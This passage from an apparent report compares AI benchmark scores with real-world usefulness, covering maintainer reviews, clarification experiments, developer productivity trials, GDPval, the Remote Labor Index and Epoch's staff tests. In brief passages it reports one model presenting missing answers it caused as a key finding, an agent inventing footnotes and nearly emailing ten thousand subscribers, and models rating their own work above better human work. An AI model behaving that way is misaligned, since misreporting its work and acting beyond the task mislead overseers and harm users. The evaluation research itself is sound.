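GPT-5 ranks second on tests but ties for last in maintainers' judgments, and the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.5. This correlation is weak evidence because there are only five models and METR had to extrapolate beyond the range of task lengths in the benchmark. The same model is best in both columns, but the test scores would have been little help to a buyer who couldn't get it and had to choose among the next three.

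These models are all at least a year old. According to The Decoder, METR's Joel Becker, one of the researchers, argued that AI is improving quickly enough to close even large gaps soon. FrontierCode, a benchmark graded by what a maintainer would accept, gives some idea of how newer models perform. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led on the 50 hardest tasks of an earlier version with 13.4%, according to AI Beat (2026). It scored 51.8% on the wider set of 150. The best score on the current version is 45.5%. The tasks have changed, so these figures don't measure progress, but they show that leading models still struggled to write acceptable patches in 2026.

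### A working patch that wasn't ready to merge

METR's *Research Update* (2025), the forerunner of the maintainer study, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed all the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's own researchers reviewed 15 of its patches, only four of which had passed the tests, and judged none ready to merge.

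One of the four was for stdlib, a library for the programming language JavaScript. The issue asks for a function that cuts out part of a text and counts characters as a reader would see them. This is harder than it sounds because JavaScript may store one visible character as several units. An emoji of a family of four, for example, takes 11.

Suppose the text is three emoji: a tulip, a family and a pointing hand. Counting starts at 0, so slicing from position 1 up to position 2 should return the family. JavaScript's ordinary slicing command would return half of the tulip, which is not a readable character.

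The model's function returned the family. It also handled Hindi and Chinese text, and negative positions, which count back from the end. It passed all 26 tests, and METR's reviewers considered its core code functionally identical to the human version. But they still found four problems with the patch:

- It didn't include adequate tests of its own.
- Its documentation was missing or below the project's standard.
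- It broke the project's formatting rules.
- It was longer than necessary, with redundant checks on the input and new code for counting characters, although the project already had a function for that.

None of these problems made the function return a wrong answer in the tests. But the maintainers would have to read the extra counting code and keep it working for as long as the function exists. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix everything.

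No maintainer reviewed this patch, and under the rules of the 2026 study the missing tests would not have counted against it. A patch that isn't ready to merge may still be useful. METR estimated that the four passing patches needed an average of 26 minutes' work, while the original developers spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task in the set. Starting from the model's patch might save a developer time, if checking it didn't take too long.

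The issue for another task in the same study was slightly ambiguous. It called for a function that applies an operation to each item in a list, but didn't specify whether the function should then return the list. A developer who was unsure could have asked. The model's version returned the list, the project's version returned nothing, and both passed the tests.

### Issues with the details removed

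In SWE-bench, a model can't take part in the discussions where developers decide what an issue requires. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models on issues that lacked important details, which the models could ask for.

They used the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which reviewers had selected partly for their clear descriptions. GPT-4o wrote a summary of each one that kept the general problem but left out the details needed to solve it. Six models then worked under three conditions:

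- With the full issue, the model received the original report and the developers' comments, and could not ask questions.
- With the reduced issue, it received only the summary and could not ask questions.
- With the reduced issue and questions, it received the summary and could question a simulated user.

GPT-4o also simulated the user, answering questions only from the full report and a list of the files to change. One summary referred only to "a method" that fails when it receives raw bytes. Claude Sonnet 4 asked which method, and the simulated user named `Header.fromstring`. On another issue, Llama 3.1 asked about workarounds and learned nothing because the report didn't mention any.

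Every model solved more of the reduced issues when it could ask questions, by as much as 74%, but none solved as many as it did with the full issues. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many issues as it did with full information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku reached up to 80% of their full-information performance, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%.

Those results show what the models could do when they were told that details were missing and were required to ask. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each model either the full issue or the reduced one and let it decide whether to ask. They used a neutral instruction to ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger one which added that the model's success depended on having all the relevant details. The table shows how often the models asked.

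| Model | Neutral, details missing | Neutral, full issue | Strong, details missing | Strong, full issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model that notices missing details should ask often in the first and third columns and rarely in the others. Only Claude Sonnet 4 came close to this pattern, and only with the strong instruction. Llama 3.1 asked about as often when nothing was missing, so its questions don't show that it noticed missing details. Qwen3 Coder never asked, although it solves about as many ordinary SWE-bench issues as Claude Sonnet 4. A buyer who relied on that benchmark would not have known how differently the two models handle incomplete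 requests.

A model can sometimes find the missing detail in the code, so failing to ask isn't always a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to explore the project first and then ask only about what it couldn't find there. It asked roughly four questions per issue and learned nearly as much as Qwen3 Coder did with six when the instructions required questions. The experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, so it would have missed any asked later.

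A model may also guess correctly. In one reduced issue, about how software should interpret two-digit years, Qwen3 Coder recalled the relevant internet standard, assumed that the existing cutoff was wrong and produced a correct fix. It may have known the standard, or it may have seen this fix in training, given the evidence of contamination in SWE-bench Verified. Either way, a correct guess makes the reduced issue look less harmful than it would be in a private project that the model has never seen.

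The summaries also differed from most real unclear issues, which more often include code or an error message even when something important is missing. Models' performance might therefore drop less on real issues, but models might also find it harder to notice missing information, since a detailed report can look complete. Real users may also be less patient than GPT-4o and may not know the answers.

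All six models are now old, and work on the problem continues. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (October 2026) evaluates how models clarify requirements across whole software projects. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses rewards to encourage useful questions.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

Acceptance by a maintainer still doesn't show whether a model saves anyone time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR in a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

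The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The best models at the time could solve between 40% and 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR later suggested that the slowdown is slightly less surprising if maintainers would have rejected many of those solutions. The recorded time included changes that reviewers requested, so a working patch that needed tidying up would not have counted as finished.

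METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours unaided. AI makes no difference to five of them and cuts the others to one hour each, so the total falls from 40 hours to 25. If the developer submits only the first five tasks, the trial will find no benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking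 part. METR thinks AI was probably speeding up developers by early 2026, but can't say by how much.

### Twice as many code changes at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target that within a year each engineer would merge twice as many pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before merging. Developers submitted an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, about 2.1 times as many.

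AI was probably not responsible for the whole increase. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI use at its April 2026 level raised output by about 46%, though some other methods gave smaller estimates. The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

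The company merged 85% of pull requests at the end of the period, down slightly from 91%. That is far above the acceptance rate in METR's study, although by then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The figures aren't comparable, because a developer can correct or discard a model's work before submitting it and revise it again after a review. The company had also changed how it reviewed code:

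| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests had meanwhile grown to 3.1 times its earlier level. For every 100 pull requests before, about 11 had no human review. By the end there were 310, about 99 of them without human review. The number of changes merged without human review had therefore risen roughly ninefold, and a merge had become weaker evidence that a person considered the code acceptable.

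The researchers also looked at reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. The share of reverts fell slightly, when it should have risen if careless reviewing had let in a lot of bad code. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't rule out a gradual one, because a team reverts a change only if someone notices a problem. Bugs repaired with another pull request don't show up as reverts, and neither does code that works but is hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, and nobody knows how many of them repaired new AI-written code. However, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

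### More code, fewer extra releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The most advanced tools were agents that work on a task without supervision. Developers who had adopted these as well as the earlier tools made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (packaged versions that people can install).

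Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that people still have to do after the code exists, such as reviewing it and deciding what to release. They estimate that the "elasticity of substitution" between the AI's output and human effort is 0.25. An elasticity of 0 would mean that one can't replace the other at all, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, shows the effect:

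output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here C is the amount of code and H is the human work, and both are 1 before AI. The exponent comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If C rises 180% to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by just 26%. The full model has several stages but works on the same principle.

The researchers found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which may well have gained more.

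### Why the measures disagree

These studies can all be right, because they measure different things. Becker's team fixed the tasks before deciding who could use AI, so a developer gained nothing by writing longer code or making more changes. Counts of commits and pull requests can be inflated in these ways, but they include work that developers would never have started without AI, which a trial of fixed tasks leaves out.

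The type of project matters too. The developers in Becker's study worked on mature projects that they already knew very well and that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. The estimate for older repositories was 12%, which could easily be due to chance. Experience with the tools may also have contributed, since developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first adopted AI and then kept growing as they used it more.

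Better models are another possible explanation, and the most relevant one for anyone who chooses a model by its benchmark score. He and colleagues tried to measure the effect of three new Claude models released during the study. As a check, they tested for an effect in August 2025, before any of the three came out, and found one that appeared to be as large as the effects of the releases. They therefore can't tell from their data whether developers gained more from models with higher scores.

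## Building tests from paid professional work

Software work is unusually easy to turn into tests because much of the code is public and a program can check the result, although audits of SWE-bench found that many of its checks were faulty. Most other paid work has neither advantage. A floor plan or a sales presentation usually belongs to a client, and no program can decide whether it is good enough to pay for. A test-builder has to obtain examples of such work, decide how much of the original situation to keep, and find people to judge the results.

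Three tests use paid professional work. OpenAI built GDPval around the occupations that matter most to the US economy. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from freelance jobs. Epoch AI built its test from its own staff's work.

### Choosing the jobs and the files

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations that pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of computer work, 44 across all nine. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a detailed request, the finished work and, in about two-thirds of cases, reference files such as spreadsheets or drawings. A task takes a professional roughly seven to nine hours on average.

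*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most of them completed jobs bought from freelancers. The researchers advertised on the freelance platform Upwork and paid an average of $41 per project for the brief, the input files and the finished product. The projects range from animation and architecture to data analysis, and took the freelancers an average of 28.9 hours.

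Neither set is a random sample of paid work. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on personal data, proprietary software or talking to other people. Mazeika's team kept 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. They dropped jobs that require working with a client or a team. They also dropped back-end programming, because graders couldn't easily check it in a web browser.

Epoch drew its tasks from a single workplace, its own. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the design of experiments. Each model got roughly the context that a new employee would get, with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt without human help. This is closer to a real job than giving the model a folder of selected files, because the model has to find some of what it needs. However, good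 results at Epoch might not carry over to other workplaces, such as an accountancy firm.

The choice of fields can also affect which model comes first. The research firm SemiAnalysis built the GDPx test from 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design, finance and law. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it is a mistake to select fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, because the most capable models are too expensive for much ordinary work. They left out government and real estate for this reason. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on their test, but Claude Fable 5.2 was well ahead of it on Epoch's test.

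### Graders, agreement and secrecy

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch's staff test (October round) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 projects, mostly from Upwork | 11 tasks from one organisation |
| Files and context | Full request, often with reference files | Brief and input files | Roughly what a new employee gets |
| Reference work | An experienced professional's | The freelancer's | Epoch's standard for its employees |
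| Graders | Professionals in the same occupation, who compare unlabelled work | Three trained evaluators, by majority vote | Epoch, with a rubric |
| Agreement between graders | 71% | 94.4% | No figure in Epoch's summary |
| Secrecy | 220 tasks public, the rest private | 10 projects public, 230 private | Some examples public |

The agreement of 94.4% for the Remote Labor Index looks far better than GDPval's 71%, but it says little about the graders, because nearly all the work they saw in 2025 was a failure. Suppose each grader had accepted 2.9% of the projects at random, without opening the files. Two graders would have agreed on

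0.971² + 0.029² ≈ 94.4%

of them. A more informative figure comes from a second exercise, in which the graders chose the better of two AI products or called them equal. They gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, where chance would give 33%, and chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the main measure to fall as the models' work improves.

GDPval's 71% means that one grader's opinion isn't very reliable. Suppose that one of the two pieces of work really is better and that each grader recognises it with probability q. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

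q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

and q is about 82%. A majority of three such graders would be right about 92% of the time. GDPval does use three graders for each piece of work. The calculation ignores ties, and some disagreements must be about taste, where neither grader is wrong.

The grading also wasn't always blind. OpenAI removed the models' names from the files but didn't change their style, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

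### GPT-5 at 39% and at 1.7%

The GDPval and Remote Labor Index papers both came out in October 2025 and tested GPT-5. On GDPval, graders preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's in 39% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, it completed four of the 240 projects (1.7%) to the freelancer's standard.

The freelance projects were several times longer, and more of them required video, sound or three-dimensional design. GDPval graders decide which of two pieces of work is better, even if both are bad, whereas Remote Labor Index graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the product. Many of the models' products were unusable by that standard. Graders found 45.6% of them poor in quality, 35.7% incomplete and 17.6% corrupted, and a product could have more than one fault. One kind of failure was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

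Scores on both tests have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result in the GDPval paper, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the professionals, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). On the Remote Labor Index, Manus had the best score in October 2025, at 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

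With about 240 projects, a score of 41.3% has a margin of error of around six points either way, so chance can't explain the rise or Fable's lead. The order of the models in 2025 was much less certain, because Manus completed six projects and the weakest model completed two. Manus's six projects were also cheaper than average, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 available, or 1.2%.

A high win rate does not translate directly into time saved, because someone has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the saving from a simple routine in which a professional asks the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

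M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R is the time to review its work, w is its win rate and H is the professional's own time. For GPT-5, that comes to

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

compared with 404 minutes without the model. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professional, but the routine saves only about 11% of the time. The real saving could be larger, since a professional would often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again. When other experts rated a sample of the work that had lost to the human version, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". But they also rated about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and the calculation doesn't include the cost of such mistakes.

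### Epoch's results and its benchmark index

Epoch repeated its staff test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models reached the level expected of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

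These percentages are the share of rubric items the work satisfied. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that a score of 65% does not mean a job is 65% automated, because a model may satisfy the easy items and miss the hard ones. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, set the models' word limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Such a report could satisfy the items for running the experiment and presenting the results but still be worthless to a reader.

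There were no complete successes, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks makes sense for a test meant to track what models can't yet do, but it means the pass rate will understate how much of Epoch's work they can do.

Epoch also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. GPT-6.2 Astra later roughly tied with it, so the index did not indicate that one would do much better than the other at Epoch's own work. A combined score can also hide differences between fields. When GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the index, Lee found that it had set a record in mathematics but was behind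 Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

This clearly shows that models can tie on benchmarks yet perform differently at work, but it is very weak evidence about whether the two kinds of test rank models similarly. Two models make only one pair, and because these two tied on one test, there is no order to compare with their order on the other. Even all six models would be too few for a precise estimate. With six models and no ties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

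The number of tasks is another limit. Suppose that the November round also had 11 tasks, and that Fable's lead over Astra varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the average lead would be

25 / √11 ≈ 7.5 points

and the 95% margin of error would be about 17 points, as large as the lead itself. The true lead could then be close to zero or more than 30 points. It could also disappear in another workplace, as GDPx suggests.

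### One rubric score worked through

Epoch's rubrics give credit for partly successful work, and so do HealthBench's. HealthBench, which was used in the comparison of general models with clinical tools, is a set of 5,000 health conversations that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Physicians wrote the criteria for a good reply. A rubric of this kind can also deduct points for harmful advice.

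In an invented example, the woman with abdominal pain writes that her stomach has hurt since last night and that the pain has moved to the lower right. She asks if she can wait until Monday to see a doctor, and two models reply.

| Criterion | Points | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to go to an emergency department today | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Asks whether she could be pregnant | 7 | 0 | 7 |
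| Explains that this could be appendicitis | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Uses words she will understand | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Recommends a laxative | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Total | 25 possible | 12 | 12 |

Each reply scores 12/25, or 48%. The first sends her to hospital but also suggests a laxative, which can make an inflamed appendix more likely to burst. The second asks a good question but doesn't send her to hospital. Because the percentages are the same, this difference appears only in the rubric's line-by-line scores.

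Averages over thousands of conversations can also hide such failures. The survey reports that the best models' average scores on HealthBench doubled within a year, but performance was a third lower in the worst cases. Models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context.

One remedy is to decide in advance which criteria a reply must meet. *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*, from People Managing People, describes an Upwork study that did this for 322 completed jobs. Freelancers wrote between 5 and 20 criteria for each job and labelled each one critical, important, optional or a pitfall. A model completed a job only if it met every critical and important criterion. The result therefore depends heavily on the labels. In the invented example, the second reply would fail if emergency advice were critical. The first would pass only if the pregnancy question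 were optional and a pitfall didn't count as a failure.

Mazeika's team tried rubrics for the Remote Labor Index but dropped them because a product could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, especially in design. Their graders judged the work as a whole instead. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* were similarly better at ranking whole documents than at marking them against a checklist. A rubric does, however, make it easier to see why a model lost points, which helps people decide which parts of a job to hand over.

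### Renewing the questions

*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) relies on twice-yearly updates instead of secrecy to defend against contamination. It turns recent peer-reviewed case reports into questions that follow a patient through the whole course of care. The current version has 1,407 case reports and 6,605 questions, and 239 physicians took part in the work. The best of 26 models reached a "case accuracy" of 35.7%.

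As in the legal tests, all-or-nothing marking could explain a low figure like this. Cases average 4.7 questions, so if a model had to get every question in a case right to pass it, the model could score 35.7% while answering about 80% of the individual questions correctly (0.8^4.7 ≈ 0.35).

Renewing the cases makes it harder to compare results over time. If one model scores 36% on the spring cases and a newer one scores 42% on the autumn cases, the autumn cases may have been easier. To find out, the test-builders would have to run the older model on the autumn cases too, which is impossible once its developer has withdrawn it. Doctors also tend to publish case reports about unusual patients, so even a current set of reports does not reflect the patients on a ward in a typical week.

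### What a realistic test costs

Expert judgement is expensive. OpenAI ran each model three times on GDPval's 220 public tasks and had three professionals grade each result:

220 × 3 × 3 = 1,980 comparisons

A comparison took more than an hour on average, so testing one model this way takes about a year of one person's working time. Testing a model on the Remote Labor Index takes only about 137 hours, with three graders each spending an average of 11.4 minutes on each of the 240 projects. They could work quickly partly because an empty file or an eight-second video is easy to reject. A convincing building plan with one wrong measurement would take longer to assess, and the graders' 20-minute limit may become too short.

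OpenAI also trained a model to grade GDPval. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, only five percentage points less often than the human graders agreed with each other. It is much faster and cheaper, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for human graders. One reason for caution is that a model may give higher ratings to work like its own. Hong found that the models in Epoch's November test rated their own output above better human work.

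del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-Building Benchmarks*, try to avoid the cost of collecting work tasks by having models create exams about them. Such exams are easy to renew and to run again. However, they bring back the original problem, because someone still has to show that a good score on the exam predicts good work.

Realism also makes a test harder to repeat. A model that gets the same files and no internet access faces the same task each time, but if it can search the web and use online accounts, the websites may change between runs. A model with that access can also do real damage. In Epoch's small forerunner of the staff test, in February 2026, a researcher asked ChatGPT's agent to copy an article into the newsletter's publishing software. The agent invented the footnotes, and at one point its cursor was over the button that would have sent the article to more than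 ten thousand subscribers. A safe copy of the newsletter would have removed that risk, but building one takes work, and it may not reproduce the quirks that caused the trouble.

The conflict between privacy and openness has no complete solution either. Anyone can inspect GDPval's 220 public tasks for mistakes, but developers can also train on them. The 230 private projects in the Remote Labor Index are better protected from training, but outsiders can't audit them as they audited SWE-bench. The files may also be confidential, so freelancers could sell only work they had permission to share, and legal test-builders mostly have to invent their files. Both tests publish a few tasks, which lets readers see what the work looks like but not check whether the hidden tasks are sound.

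### The mess that a full brief removes

Suppose an analyst's manager writes, "Can you update the budget for Thursday?" The shared folder contains two versions. A colleague changed the exchange rate in one of them last week and told only the manager. The analyst has to find out which version to use, whether the manager wants a spreadsheet or a slide, and who will read it. A GDPval request would name the file, give the exchange rate and describe the format, leaving mostly calculation and presentation.

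Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are "precisely-specified and one-shot", whereas in a real job it often takes effort to work out what to do. To test the effect, they cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter versions, and struggled especially to work out the context.

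Even the shorter requests were tidier than the manager's message, because the model still had the right files and nobody changed the task halfway through. The experiment also didn't measure whether a model would ask sensible questions, since nobody was there to answer them. The freelance projects have a similar limit, because they leave out any early misunderstandings with the client and the messages that resolved them. Freelancers supplied the briefs, and Mazeika's team checked them for completeness and asked for missing material where necessary.

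Epoch's method keeps more of the disorder of real work, since the models must search a workspace as a new employee would. But a new employee can also ask a colleague, and the models had no human help. The test may therefore understate how useful they would be to someone who answered their questions.

### Is the gap between verifiable and open-ended work growing?

A task is verifiable if someone can check the result easily and reliably, for instance by running a program or comparing a number. Developers can use such checks to train models as well as test them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in how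 people and organisations work.

Epoch's results fit part of this view. In October, the leading models were better at coding and data analysis than at designing informative experiments or interpreting the results. In November, their research mostly reused existing ideas and relied on first attempts, and they had trouble picking out the main findings. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave recent models a research problem that human researchers had already solved in a paper the models had never seen. The models had to invent a training method, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

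That last result also shows that the two categories overlap. A training method's result is verifiable, because anyone can measure how much the method improves a model, but the search for a new method is open-ended and can still be hard even though the result is easy to check.

The Remote Labor Index provides the strongest evidence against a growing gap. Many of its projects involve design, sound or animation, and people have to judge the products as a whole. The best score on these projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. It should have risen slowly if models were improving mainly where programs can check the answers.

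The two claims can still both be true. In an invented example, a model's success rate rises from 50% to 95% on verifiable tasks and from 3% to 41% on open-ended ones. The open-ended rate grows almost fourteenfold, but the gap widens from 47 points to 54. If the verifiable rate then stays near its ceiling while the open-ended rate keeps rising, the gap will shrink. A fast rise on paid projects is therefore compatible with models being further behind on open-ended work than before. It would disprove a claim that models are stuck on such work, but Kapoor and his colleagues don't make that claim.

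The paid projects also cover only some kinds of open-ended work. A freelancer who designs a logo has a finished brief and a client who will accept or reject the result, but a researcher at Epoch may have to decide which question is worth asking and has no brief to check that choice against. To measure whether the gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks is growing, researchers would have to give successive models the same set of each, with both sets taking people about equally long.
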